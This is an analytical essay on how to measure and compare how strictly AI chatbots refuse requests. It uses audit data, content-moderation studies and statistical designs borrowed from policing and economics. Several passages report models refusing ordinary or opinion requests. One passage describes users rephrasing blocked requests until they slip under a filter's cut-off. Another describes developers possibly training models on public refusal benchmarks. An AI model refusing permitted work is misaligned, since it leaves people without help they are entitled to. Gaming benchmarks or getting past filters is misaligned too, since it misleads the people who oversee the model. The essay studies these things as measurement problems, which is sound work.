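The board tested these differences with a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences in refusal rates among models, jurisdictions and targets. For critical material, the odds of refusal were 8.63 times as high in restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27.10. The interval is wide partly because each group had only five jurisdictions. The rise in the pooled refusal rate from 14% to 34% multiplies the odds by only 3.2. Most of the gap between the two ratios probably arises because the models differ enormously in how often they refuse,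 and pooling such different models shrinks an odds ratio. For opinions, the odds ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.80, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible.

The definition of refusal was broad enough to include flyers that were neutral about their target and opinions that gave both sides without a yes or no. Refusal rates for opinions were equal, but the answers differed. When models answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, and more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against restrictive ones.

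The audit gives refusal rates for critical material for individual models, and this makes it useful for comparing policies.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
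| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

(These rates come from the study's text. Its table on Taiwan conflicts with them, giving Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25% there. The two agree if the table lists six models in the wrong order.)

GPT-5.2 refused more often than DeepSeek-V3 when requests concerned permissive jurisdictions and less often when they concerned restrictive ones. In a mix of only these two kinds of request, DeepSeek-V3 would refuse more overall only if at least 59% concerned restrictive jurisdictions. That threshold is uncertain because each refusal rate comes from about 200 responses to 40 prompts. The 11-point difference for restrictive jurisdictions has a margin of error of at least 9 points.

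The audit can't show why the models treat the two groups differently. Flyers against the Thai king and flyers against King Charles are subject to different laws, but they also pose different dangers to whoever hands them out, and some of the refusals mentioned that danger. The Oversight Board also says it can't determine the cause.

Repeating an audit with fixed prompts can reveal policy changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) does this with more than 400 social issues and reports detecting policy changes that companies had not announced. Fixed prompts rule out the kind of false alarm that the unchanged GPT-4-Turbo snapshot produced.

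### User context belongs in the request

Auditors usually send bare prompts, but real requests often include details about the user that can change the answer. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open-weight models how a particular kind of person would label a text. They used 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman", with three labelling tasks and nine phrasings.

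On the task of rating offensive language, Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18% of prompts with a persona and 0.03% of prompts without one. Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.67% for "a Black person" and 4.24% for "an able-bodied person" across models and tasks.

These prompts describe somebody else's view, so they don't show how a model would treat a Black or Muslim user. The refusal counts are also doubtful, because the keyword list counted responses that began with "No" as refusals, and "No" could be an ordinary answer to whether a certain person would label a text as offensive. The researchers conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects, since the choice of model and task mattered more.

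Some models' refusal rates depended heavily on how the question was worded. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65% of the offensiveness prompts that didn't specify an answer format. Its average across three equally common formats was 13.18%, so it must have refused almost none of the prompts that asked for only a label. The Oversight Board's system prompt told models to follow the user's instructions exactly, and its opinion questions required a yes or no, so less forceful wording might have produced more refusals.

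Comparing strictness therefore requires giving both systems the same context, which should resemble what real users provide. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health benchmark, gives a possible example. On the same 610 conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused 10 and Claude Fable 5 refused 3, with no overlap. Many of the requests Opus 5 refused were about psychiatric medication or written as if by clinicians, while all three that Fable 5 refused concerned neurodegeneration. Both models refused again when the testers resent the requests, so the lack of overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model is more lenient on every request, and which one refuses more could depend on how many users are clinicians.

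### Two models, one prompt

Some websites routinely collect suitable comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, two models answer it, and the user votes for the better response. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from the site. A classifier labelled 2.66% of the responses as refusals on ethical grounds and another 3.21% as refusals for technical reasons, such as lacking live data.

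Pasch's main result is about users' preferences. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while normal answers won 36%. The paper doesn't give refusal rates for each model, so readers can't use its results to rank models by strictness, though they could use the underlying data.

OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that received ethical refusals in Pasch's data. The tool can miss risky prompts, so this figure doesn't establish that most of those refusals were unnecessary. We also can't calculate how often models refuse unflagged prompts, because Pasch ran the tool only on prompts that a model had refused, and we don't know how many other prompts were unflagged.

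To compare two models, an observer can count the prompts that only one of them refused. Suppose A refuses a prompt with probability a and B refuses it with probability b, independently. The chance that only A refuses is a × (1 − b), and the chance that only B refuses is b × (1 − a). Dividing the first by the second gives

[a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

The odds ratio for refusal is A's odds of refusing a prompt divided by B's. If it is the same for every prompt, the number of prompts only A refuses divided by the number only B refuses estimates it, whatever the mix of prompts. In the running example, the odds ratio is about 2.0 for ordinary requests, 1.8 for borderline ones and 1.6 for prohibited ones. The earlier replay of 10,000 of A's requests had about 60 refusals by A alone and 33 by B alone, which gives a ratio of 1.8.

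Two models often share too few prompts to compare directly. If 50 models had been paired equally often in Pasch's data, each pair would have shared about 41 prompts and produced about two ethical refusals in total. Analysts can fill the gaps with indirect comparisons through other models. If model A's odds of refusal are twice model C's, and C's are 0.9 times model B's, then A's are 1.8 times B's. But this estimate can be wrong if the models' relative strictness varies by topic, because the prompts A and C shared may cover different topics from those C and B shared.

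Comparing each model's refusal rate over all its appearances is more likely to mislead. Arena, which runs the site, shows the best models more often, and models join and leave at different times. A model that appeared mostly in one month received mostly that month's prompts, which may have been riskier or safer than usual.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, also use paired comparisons from the site and find that proprietary models refuse more than open-source ones. They argue that this difference helps weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If so, open-source models will tend to receive riskier requests in ordinary use, and their crude refusal rates will overstate their strictness.

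### Weighting an audit by published usage

Risky prompts usually make up a far larger share of an audit than of ordinary traffic. If an auditor sent equal numbers of ordinary, borderline and prohibited requests, A would refuse 36.7% and B 32.4%, though their crude rates are 1.05% and 2.71%. When a company publishes how often people use its product for each purpose, the auditor can standardise both systems' refusal rates to those shares.

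Weighting makes the ordinary requests much more important. Suppose the auditor sends 100 ordinary requests to A and sees no refusals. Their true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%. Since ordinary requests make up 97% of A's mix, this leaves an uncertainty of about 2.9 percentage points, nearly three times A's overall refusal rate. An auditor who plans to weight the results should therefore use most of the prompts for ordinary requests, even though hardly any will be refused.

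Published categories may describe topics, such as health or programming, when the auditor needs levels of risk. An auditor who knows that 5% of conversations concern health still doesn't know how many ask about lethal doses. Health questions from an exam may also differ from users' questions. One remedy is to sort WildChat conversations by topic, measure each system's refusal rate within each topic, and weight those rates by the published shares. This corrects for WildChat's outdated balance of topics, but not for changes in what people ask within a topic. The published shares also have to use the same unit as the audit, such as conversations.

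### When the mix is unknown

Even without usage statistics, the auditor can bound the policy effect. For any mix of requests applied to both deployments, the difference between their refusal rates is the average of the differences within each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of the mix. The policy effect therefore lies between the smallest and largest of those differences.

In the running example, B's refusal rate is lower than A's by 0.05 percentage points for ordinary requests, 8 for borderline ones and 5 for prohibited ones. The policy effect (B minus A) therefore lies between −8 and −0.05 points for any mix of requests applied to both deployments. B is more lenient whatever the mix, provided that requests within each stratum are alike.

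A rough idea of the mix narrows the range a lot. If borderline requests make up at most 10% of the mix and prohibited ones at most 2%, the largest possible effect is

0.88 × (−0.05) + 0.10 × (−8) + 0.02 × (−5) = −0.94 points

If the differences have opposite signs in different strata, as with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3, the range includes zero. The auditor can then report the mix at which the ranking changes, and readers can judge which side of that mix a deployment is likely to be on.

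The auditor also has to estimate the differences between the systems, and the smallest is the hardest to estimate. Detecting the 0.05-point difference on ordinary requests would require sending each system about 47,000 of them, by the same standard as the earlier sample sizes. A smaller audit could show that B is more lenient on borderline and prohibited requests, but not whether it is more lenient on a mix made up almost entirely of ordinary requests.

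### Audited systems and real products

An audit through an API may test a different system from the one most people use. The Oversight Board turned off the optional content filters on the cloud services it used to reach the models. This suited its aim of testing the underlying models, but an app with those filters on could refuse more requests.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the API and the website. They conclude that the websites consistently moderate more, but the size of the gap depends on who judged it. The table shows how many of the 100 answer pairs each judge thought were more moderated on one side.

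| Judge | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Only Claude Haiku's judgments showed gaps too large to attribute to chance, and they matched the human annotators' on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. Each statement went through each route only once, and "moderated" covers more than refusals, so the study is weak evidence of a general difference. An auditor describing a consumer product should enter at least some of the prompts through the product itself and check whether the refusals match.

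Prompt sets can also leak into training. If B's developer had trained B to answer a public set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, B would refuse fewer of them than of similar new prompts. The Oversight Board's templates are public, and researchers have built several benchmarks from WildChat, so both could leak this way. The auditor can keep some prompts of the same kinds unpublished. If B's advantage over A is much larger on the public prompts than on the unpublished ones, leakage is a likely reason.

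### Explaining a gap in field rates

An audit alone can't explain why one deployment refuses more than another in ordinary use, because it doesn't measure what users send. But if A and B publish their crude rates, an auditor who knows each deployment's refusal probabilities can work out which request mixes are possible. B's rate of 2.71% could come from a mix with 22% borderline requests and no prohibited ones, one with 3.1% prohibited requests and no borderline ones, or something in between.

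A's policy would refuse 4.52% of requests on the first mix and 2.91% on the second. The policy effect on B's mix is therefore between −1.82 and −0.20 points, a much narrower range than −8 to −0.05. B's crude rate is 1.66 points higher than A's, so the difference in request mixes must add between 1.86 and 3.47 points. The auditor can conclude that B's higher refusal rate comes from its users' requests, provided the audit measured the same policies that users encounter and the published rates count refusals the same way.

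## What content-moderation research does about the same problem

The numbers of post removals and account suspensions that social media platforms publish depend both on the platforms' rules and on what people post. A forum that removes 5% of its comments may have strict moderators or rude members. Moderation researchers have developed several ways to separate the two. Their methods have had to be less direct than those used to study refusals, because they usually can't replay one platform's posts through another platform's moderators.

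### Removals and prevalence

The number of removals can rise because people post more violating content, because the platform tightens its rules, or because it gets better at finding violations. Some platforms therefore also publish prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content. They estimate it by labeling the content in a random sample of views, whether or not anybody reported it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) reports that Facebook's first figure for hate speech was about one view in 1,000. Because prevalence counts views, widely seen posts have more weight, and posts removed before anyone sees them don't count.

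Park and colleagues made a similar measurement in 97 of the largest Reddit communities (subreddits), counting comments instead of views. They used classifiers tuned to miss only about 1% of violations to pick out suspicious comments, then had crowd workers check a sample. In 2016–17, about 6.25% of comments broke widely shared norms, such as those against personal attacks, and moderators removed 4.86% of these violations. In December 2020, 4.28% of comments broke the norms, and moderators removed 10.54% of the violations.

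Multiplying these figures shows that removed violations rose from about 0.30% of all comments to about 0.45%. Someone who saw only the removals might conclude that behaviour on Reddit had worsened by half, when it had probably improved. The improvement is uncertain because the two prevalence estimates have overlapping margins of error and the later one covers only three weeks.

Prevalence also depends on how much the platform removes, so it is not a pure measure of behaviour either. The table shows this for the running example, in prohibited requests per 100,000 requests.

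| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited and refused | 450 | 1,700 |
| Prohibited and answered | 50 | 300 |
| All prohibited | 500 | 2,000 |

The second row is the closest equivalent of prevalence. It is six times as high for B because B receives four times as many prohibited requests and answers 1.5 times as large a share of them (15% against 10%). An observer who has both of the first two rows can work out the share of prohibited requests and the probability of refusing them. Operators who publish refusal rates could provide the second row by labelling a random sample of answered requests, but the sample would have to be large. For A, 60,000 answers would include only about 30 to prohibited requests.

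### Would a neutral rule produce the same gap?

American conservatives have long complained that social media companies suspend them more often than liberals. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues studied this in a *Nature* paper, which MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump group and 4.5% of the pro-Biden group.

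The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople separately rated 60 news sites for trustworthiness, and the fourfold difference appeared with either set of ratings. A rule against sharing low-quality news would therefore affect the Trump group more, even if the company applied it without regard to politics.

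Four times the links doesn't by itself explain 4.4 times the suspensions, because the ratio that a neutral rule produces depends on where the company sets the cut-off. Suppose the number of low-quality links per user followed a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), with an average of 1 in one group and 4 in the other. Suspending users after one link would affect 63% of the first group and 98% of the second, a ratio of 1.6. Suspending them after five would affect 0.4% and 37%, a ratio of about 100. Twitter could also suspend people for other reasons, such as spam or threats. The researchers accept that their analysis doesn't rule out bias, and argue only that the gap in suspensions is not evidence of it.

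Critics of this kind of research object that fact-checkers may lean left and that most posts contain no links. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) answered both objections in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, using data from Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Users propose notes on posts they think are misleading, and a note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of 19,569 helpful notes from January 2023 to June 2024, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample, so the volume of posts doesn't explain the difference. Users still chose which posts to write notes on, and the count leaves out misleading posts that nobody flagged.

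An observer could apply one independent rule to both deployments' requests. Suppose the rule refuses no ordinary requests, half of the borderline ones and all of the prohibited ones. It would refuse 1.75% of A's requests and 6% of B's, a ratio of 3.4. The ratio of the actual crude rates is only 2.6, so B's higher rate is no evidence that B is stricter.

The comparison can't reliably rank the two policies, though. A different neutral rule might refuse 1% of ordinary requests, 20% of borderline ones and 90% of prohibited ones. It would refuse 1.92% of A's requests and 4.3% of B's, a ratio of 2.2. The actual ratio is higher, so B would now wrongly seem stricter than A. Yule found the same weakness in indirect standardisation.

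### One hundred communities, the same comments

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, compared the moderation of 100 large subreddits. Over ten months, they recorded comments as people posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed, collecting 2.8 million removed comments. They trained a separate classifier on each subreddit to predict what its moderators would remove, then ran every classifier on the removed comments from all 100, which gave an estimate of what each community would have done with the same comment.

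Some norms were nearly universal. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), a companion paper, looked at comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would remove, and found personal attacks, racist and homophobic slurs, and abuse of moderators. Other norms applied only in some groups of subreddits, such as a norm against comments that merely said thanks. A few applied in only one or two subreddits, such as a norm against explaining new discoveries with high-school science.

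This is the method of modelling a policy from its log, extended from two deployments to a hundred. It also needs overlap. Because the researchers ran the classifiers on removed comments, the results provide little evidence about comments that every community allows.

A more serious objection is that moderators don't read everything. Park and colleagues found that moderators removed only about one violating comment in 20. They studied nearly the same subreddits in the same period. A classifier trained on removals learns a mixture of what moderators forbid and what they happen to notice, so a community with too few moderators can look lenient. Refusal logs are better in this respect because an AI system responds to every request it receives.

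Park and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers of removed and unremoved comments. This helps a classifier learn when removals are rare, but it makes the scores far too high as probabilities. To get probabilities, analysts who copy this method for refusals need to multiply each score's odds by the real odds of refusal. For example, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With A's crude rate of 1.05%, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.0106 = 0.095, or a probability of about 8.7%. Deployments with different crude rates need different corrections.

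Classifiers are most useful for versions that the operator has retired, because nobody can replay requests through those.

### Posts written by the researchers

In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, submitted about 1,200 posts they had written with randomly assigned content, and tracked which ones appeared and stayed up. The sites tended to censor posts about protests and other events with the potential for collective action, whether the posts supported or criticised the government. They generally published criticism of the state and its leaders that was unconnected to such events.

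In earlier work, the same researchers downloaded other people's posts and recorded which later disappeared. That method misses any post that a filter holds back before publication, much as a log of a model's answers misses requests that an input filter blocked. Submitting their own posts let them see these cases. Random assignment also ruled out the writers' habits and the choice of site as explanations for the difference between topics.

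The experiment measured strictness on posts the researchers wrote and submitted from new accounts. A site may treat established users differently, and the results can't show what share of its ordinary posts it censors. Matched-prompt audits of chatbots have the same limits. But an auditor can send an identical prompt to every chatbot, while a social media site might treat repeated copies of a post as spam.

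### Before and after a change in the rules

The remaining designs use changes or cut-offs in moderation. Most were built to measure how moderation affects users rather than how strict it is.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a new policy affects with the change over the same period in a group that it doesn't. The estimate is

(treated group after − treated group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

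This comparison subtracts any fixed difference between the groups, along with the effects of events that affect both equally. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new policy, an assumption analysts call parallel trends.

Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, applied this design to Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Apple, Google and Amazon cut Parler off in January 2021 over its lax moderation, and it returned a month later with stricter rules. The researchers collected 17 million posts made after the return and used random samples of tweets as the comparison. They used software to score each post's toxicity from 0 to 1, counted scores below 0.5 as zero, and averaged the scores by day.

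Before the change, Parler's average was 0.106 above Twitter's. Afterwards it was 0.024 above, so the estimated effect is −0.081 (95% interval −0.091 to −0.072). The comparison with Twitter made little difference to this estimate, because Twitter's average fell by only 0.003. The comparison mattered more for insults, which became more common on Twitter and less common on Parler.

The narrow interval doesn't account for the chance that the assumption is wrong. Parler's return followed the attack on the US Capitol and a month offline, so its users may have changed for reasons other than the new rules. The researchers found posts after the return from only 432,654 of the 4 million users in the earlier data. They describe filtering the earlier posts by date but not by user, so the departure of toxic users may account for part of the drop. Twitter, the comparison platform, also changed. It suspended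 almost a fifth of the Trump-hashtag users in Mosleh and colleagues' sample between October 2020 and July 2021. The Parler paper also attributes a spike in toxicity to the appointment of the special counsel Jack Smith, but he was appointed in November 2022, ten months after the data end.

A study of Reddit shows how much departures can matter. In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits (the "Great Ban"). In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) compared 16,540 regular members of 15 popular banned subreddits with 16,937 users of three large subreddits that survived. In the seven months after the ban, 15.6% of the banned subreddits' members posted nothing anywhere on Reddit, compared with about 2% of the comparison group. The members who stayed became 4.1% less toxic relative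 to the comparison group.

The people who left had been more toxic before the ban, averaging 0.167 on a similar scale, against 0.147 for those who stayed. After the ban, those who stayed averaged 0.141. Comparing all members before the ban (0.150) with the remaining members afterwards would show a drop of 0.009, a third of it due to departures alone. Cima and colleagues avoided this by comparing the same people before and after.

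They checked parallel trends by comparing monthly toxicity in the two groups before the ban. They also had to assume that the ban did not affect the comparison group, which they justified by noting that the two groups share no members. I find this weak, because members of the banned subreddits kept posting elsewhere on Reddit and could easily have argued with comparison users there.

Neither study measures how strict a rule is. A drop in toxicity reflects the combined effect of moderators removing posts, people leaving and people changing how they write. If the outcome is the refusal rate, difference-in-differences comes closer to measuring strictness, but it measures how one deployment's strictness changes over time and subtracts out the difference in level between the two deployments.

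For refusals, the design needs a policy change with a known date and a comparison deployment whose policy stayed the same. Suppose A tightens its policy and its crude rate rises from 1.05% to 1.60%, while B's rises from 2.71% to 2.98% with no policy change. If A's rate would otherwise have risen by as many percentage points as B's, the estimated policy effect is 0.55 − 0.27 = 0.28 points. If it would instead have risen by the same proportion as B's, about 10%, it would have reached 1.155%, and the estimated effect is about 0.45 points. Both assumptions generally can't hold when the deployments start from different rates, so the analyst has to justify one of them, and several months of earlier data would help.

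An analyst inside Anthropic could study the company's August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology classifier this way, using cybersecurity fallbacks in the same product as the comparison if the company left the cybersecurity classifier unchanged. The analyst would have to assume that users' biology and cybersecurity requests would have followed similar trends without the change, and that users did not alter their biology requests in response to the new policy. The second assumption is most plausible in the first few days after the change.

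### Just above and just below a cut-off

Many platforms give each post a risk score and automatically remove those above a cut-off. A regression discontinuity design compares posts just above the cut-off with posts just below it. These posts should be almost alike, so a sudden difference in what happens next is probably due to the removal. The design assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that people can't control precisely which side their posts fall on.

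*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, including by other participants. Hiding comments had small effects that were not statistically significant.

Their design was "fuzzy", meaning that crossing the cut-off changed the probability of removal but did not fully determine it. In such a design, the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in that probability. Suppose the system removes 10% of comments just below the cut-off and 80% of those just above it, and the writers of those comments later average 0.300 and 0.265 violations respectively. The effect of a removal is (0.265 − 0.300) / (0.80 − 0.10) = −0.05 violations. This estimate applies only to comments near the cut-off whose removal depended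 on the score, so it may not hold for flagrant abuse.

The jump in refusal probability at a filter's cut-off can measure part of the refusal policy directly. Suppose a deployment's input filter blocks every request that scores above 0.6, and the model refuses 30% of requests that score just below that. The refusal probability jumps from 30% to 100%, so the filter adds 70 percentage points to the refusal rate for requests near the cut-off. An operator could learn this without turning the filter off, provided it logs the scores of both answered and refused requests.

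If two deployments use the same classifier, comparing their cut-offs is even simpler. If the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.7, the first deployment blocks all requests that score in between and the second blocks none of them. If the classifiers differ, a score of 0.6 may mean something different for each, and comparing the cut-offs is useless.

Chatbot users can break the second assumption by rephrasing a blocked request until it gets through. Requests just below the cut-off would then include many from users who had already been blocked. An unusually large number of requests just below the cut-off would suggest this is happening, and an analyst could restrict the comparison to first messages.

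### Removals that come late

Moderators take time to remove a comment, and some people keep posting in the meantime. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, used this delay to separate the effect of a removal from the effect of whatever led someone to break the rules. They studied ChangeMyView, a subreddit for debating opinions, where about 40% of removals took more than two hours.

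Suppose moderators remove one user's comment after three hours and a second user's after slightly longer. The researchers compared the first user's last comment before the removal with that user's first comment after it. They then subtracted the change in the second user's comments around the same three-hour mark, when that user's bad comment was still up. The subtraction accounts for people calming down with time. The method assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to how users behave, which would be false if moderators dealt with the angriest people first. Matching users with nearly equal delays reduces this risk.

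The researchers found 775 such pairs for comments in other threads and 1,139 for comments in the same thread. In both groups, removal made the next comment less likely to break the rules, but had no clear effect on swearing, persuasiveness or engagement. A simpler before-and-after analysis of 2,752 other removals had suggested that all of these improved, but those users' rule-breaking had been rising before the removal, so some of the later improvement may have been a return to normal.

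These results cover only people who posted both before and after a removal, and only their next comment. The researchers call the study exploratory because they changed their hypotheses while conducting it.

Chatbots usually refuse at once, so there is no delay to use. The design could work for account warnings that an operator sends after reviewing a conversation hours later. It would then estimate how a warning affects a user's next request, but it would not measure how strict the operator is.

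### When users choose their own settings

People often choose which deployment to use, or whether to turn a safety setting on. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) tested how well statistical adjustment corrects for such choices. It used four Twitter experiments, each with millions of users, on personalised push notifications, personalised emails, the algorithmic timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications. Twitter withheld each feature from a random control group and gave it to everyone else by default, but 1% to 10% of those users turned it off.

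Milli and colleagues could therefore check estimates based on who kept each feature and who turned it off against the experimental results. They tried a simple comparison, matching, regression and weighting, with up to 12 user characteristics such as account age and number of followers. For the first three features, every method got the direction wrong. Personalisation, for example, increased the time people spent on Twitter, but all the adjusted estimates showed a decrease. For the quality filter, the direction was right but the estimates were 2.5 to 5 times too large. The standard check revealed little of this error, because weighting had made the groups look similar on nearly all the recorded characteristics.

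The same reversal could happen with refusals. Suppose an operator introduces an optional filter, and everyone sends the same number of requests. For 90% of users, the filter raises the refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The other 10% often ask about borderline subjects, and they all turn the filter off because it would raise their refusal rate from 10% to 20%. The refusal rate is then 0.5% among users with the filter on and 10% among users with it off, so the filter seems to reduce refusals even though it only adds them.

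Adjustment should work better for refusals than it did for time on Twitter, because a user's preferences can affect a refusal only through the request and the system that receives it. Preferences can affect time on the site in many ways that aren't recorded. The Twitter results are a stronger warning for analysts whose logs omit part of the request, or who adjust for users' characteristics instead of their requests.

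### Random assignment

An operator can avoid the problem by assigning the policy at random. In the optional-filter example, it could offer the filter to a random half of its users. The refusal rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45% in that half, including the people who turn the filter off, and 1.09% in the other half. Dividing the difference of 0.36 points by the 90% who keep the filter gives 0.4 points, the filter's true effect on them. Milli and colleagues calculated their experimental benchmarks this way. The division assumes that the offer has no effect on people who turn the filter off.

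Many companies introduce changes gradually anyway. If they choose at random who gets a new policy first, the users still waiting form a comparison group. If they start with one country or with paying customers, the analyst must again assume parallel trends.

The operator should randomise by user, because otherwise someone refused under one policy might retry and get an answer under the other. Each user's first request after assignment gives the cleanest measure of strictness, since neither policy could yet have changed what that user asks. To detect the difference between A's policy and B's on A's requests, the operator would need about 18,900 users in each group, the number given earlier for separate samples. Later requests also reflect how users react to refusals, so they show the policy's total effect on the refusal rate.

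Rival companies are unlikely to randomly assign their customers to each other's products, but a business that buys from two providers can approximate this by randomly sending each new conversation to one of them. This tests the live systems, including their filters and tools, without requiring anyone to rebuild them.

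## Inferring a refusal threshold from what was refused

An observer may be able to read what a deployment refused but not what it answered, as when an operator gives an auditor a random sample of its refusals. Finding that few of the refused requests were harmful does not reliably show that the deployment refuses on weak grounds and is therefore strict. Economists and statisticians have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly with loans and police searches.

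Inferring a threshold from refusals assumes that the system estimates each request's risk, the probability that a careful reviewer would judge it harmful, and refuses if the risk exceeds a threshold t. A stricter policy has a lower t.

### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to detect discrimination in lending. It compares how decisions turn out instead of how often people make them. In policing, if searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, the police seem to search Black drivers on weaker evidence. Similarly, if a smaller share of one deployment's refused requests prove harmful on review, that deployment seems to have the lower threshold for refusing.

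Suppose two deployments both refuse every request with a risk above 0.3. In the first, 90% of refused requests have a risk of 0.4 and 10% have a risk of 0.9, so reviewers find 45% of them harmful. In the second, the split is even, so reviewers find 65% harmful. Under the outcome test, the first deployment appears stricter, although both use the same threshold.

When the thresholds differ, the test can also identify the wrong deployment as stricter. Suppose the second deployment lowers its threshold to 0.2 and, for every 100 requests it already refused, now refuses another 50 with a risk of 0.25. The harmful share of its refusals falls to about 52%. Because this is above 45%, the test result would still indicate that the first deployment is stricter, even though the second now has the lower threshold.

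The average across all refused requests does not show where the threshold is, because it includes requests far above the threshold as well as those at the margin, which the system only just refuses. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The problem also affects deployments A and B. Suppose reviewers would judge all prohibited requests harmful, along with a fifth of borderline ones and no ordinary ones. They would then find 53% of A's refused requests harmful and 70% of B's. The test correctly ranks A as stricter, but almost half of this gap comes from the request mix. If B's operator adopted A's policy, 61% of B's refused requests would be harmful, and the test would still rank A as stricter even though the two policies would be identical.

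### Estimating thresholds and risks together

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, proposed the threshold test as a remedy. In their model, an officer who stops a driver sees the probability p that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if p is at least a threshold t, and the search finds contraband with probability p. Within each combination of race and police department, p follows a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 defined by its mean and how tightly the values cluster. The search rate is the share of the distribution above t, and the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband, is the mean of p within that part.

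The test needs only the numbers of stops, searches and hits for each combination of race and department. But each combination has three unknowns (the mean, the clustering and the threshold) and provides only two rates. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that the mean and the clustering each combine a race effect with a department effect. With R races and D departments, this leaves 2(D + R − 1) + DR unknowns and 2DR rates. For four races and 100 departments, that is 606 unknowns and 800 rates. The model also pulls estimates for departments with little data towards the average.

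The table shows the results for 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the inferred thresholds differ by a factor of two. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test instead suggested discrimination against Black drivers. It inferred a lower threshold for them (6% against 9%) because more of them seemed to have a high probability of carrying contraband.

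In checks by Simoiu and colleagues, the racial gap persisted in simulated data where thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop. They found only small differences with the test when they replaced race with the day of the week or the season. They couldn't check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when searching Black and Hispanic drivers, which could justify a lower threshold.

### What the rates leave open

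The threshold test depends heavily on the assumed shape of the risk distributions. In an example from the same paper, police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. For blue drivers, the figures are 64% and 44%. These rates fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. They fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well if blue drivers' risks are more spread out, so the rates alone can't show which group faces the lower threshold.

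In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) criticise the threshold test, which Goel helped to invent, as sensitive to the exact form of the model and "not identified by the data alone".

Comparing two deployments makes the problem worse. If deployments replace races and D topics replace departments, there are 4D + 2 unknowns but only 4D rates. Adding topics never removes the two extra unknowns, so the estimates depend partly on the analyst's prior assumptions. With three deployments and at least five topics, there are more rates than unknowns. Even then, the model assumes that the difference between two deployments' users follows the same pattern in every topic. A security tool's users may send riskier requests than the public about hacking but not about cookery, which would break this assumption.

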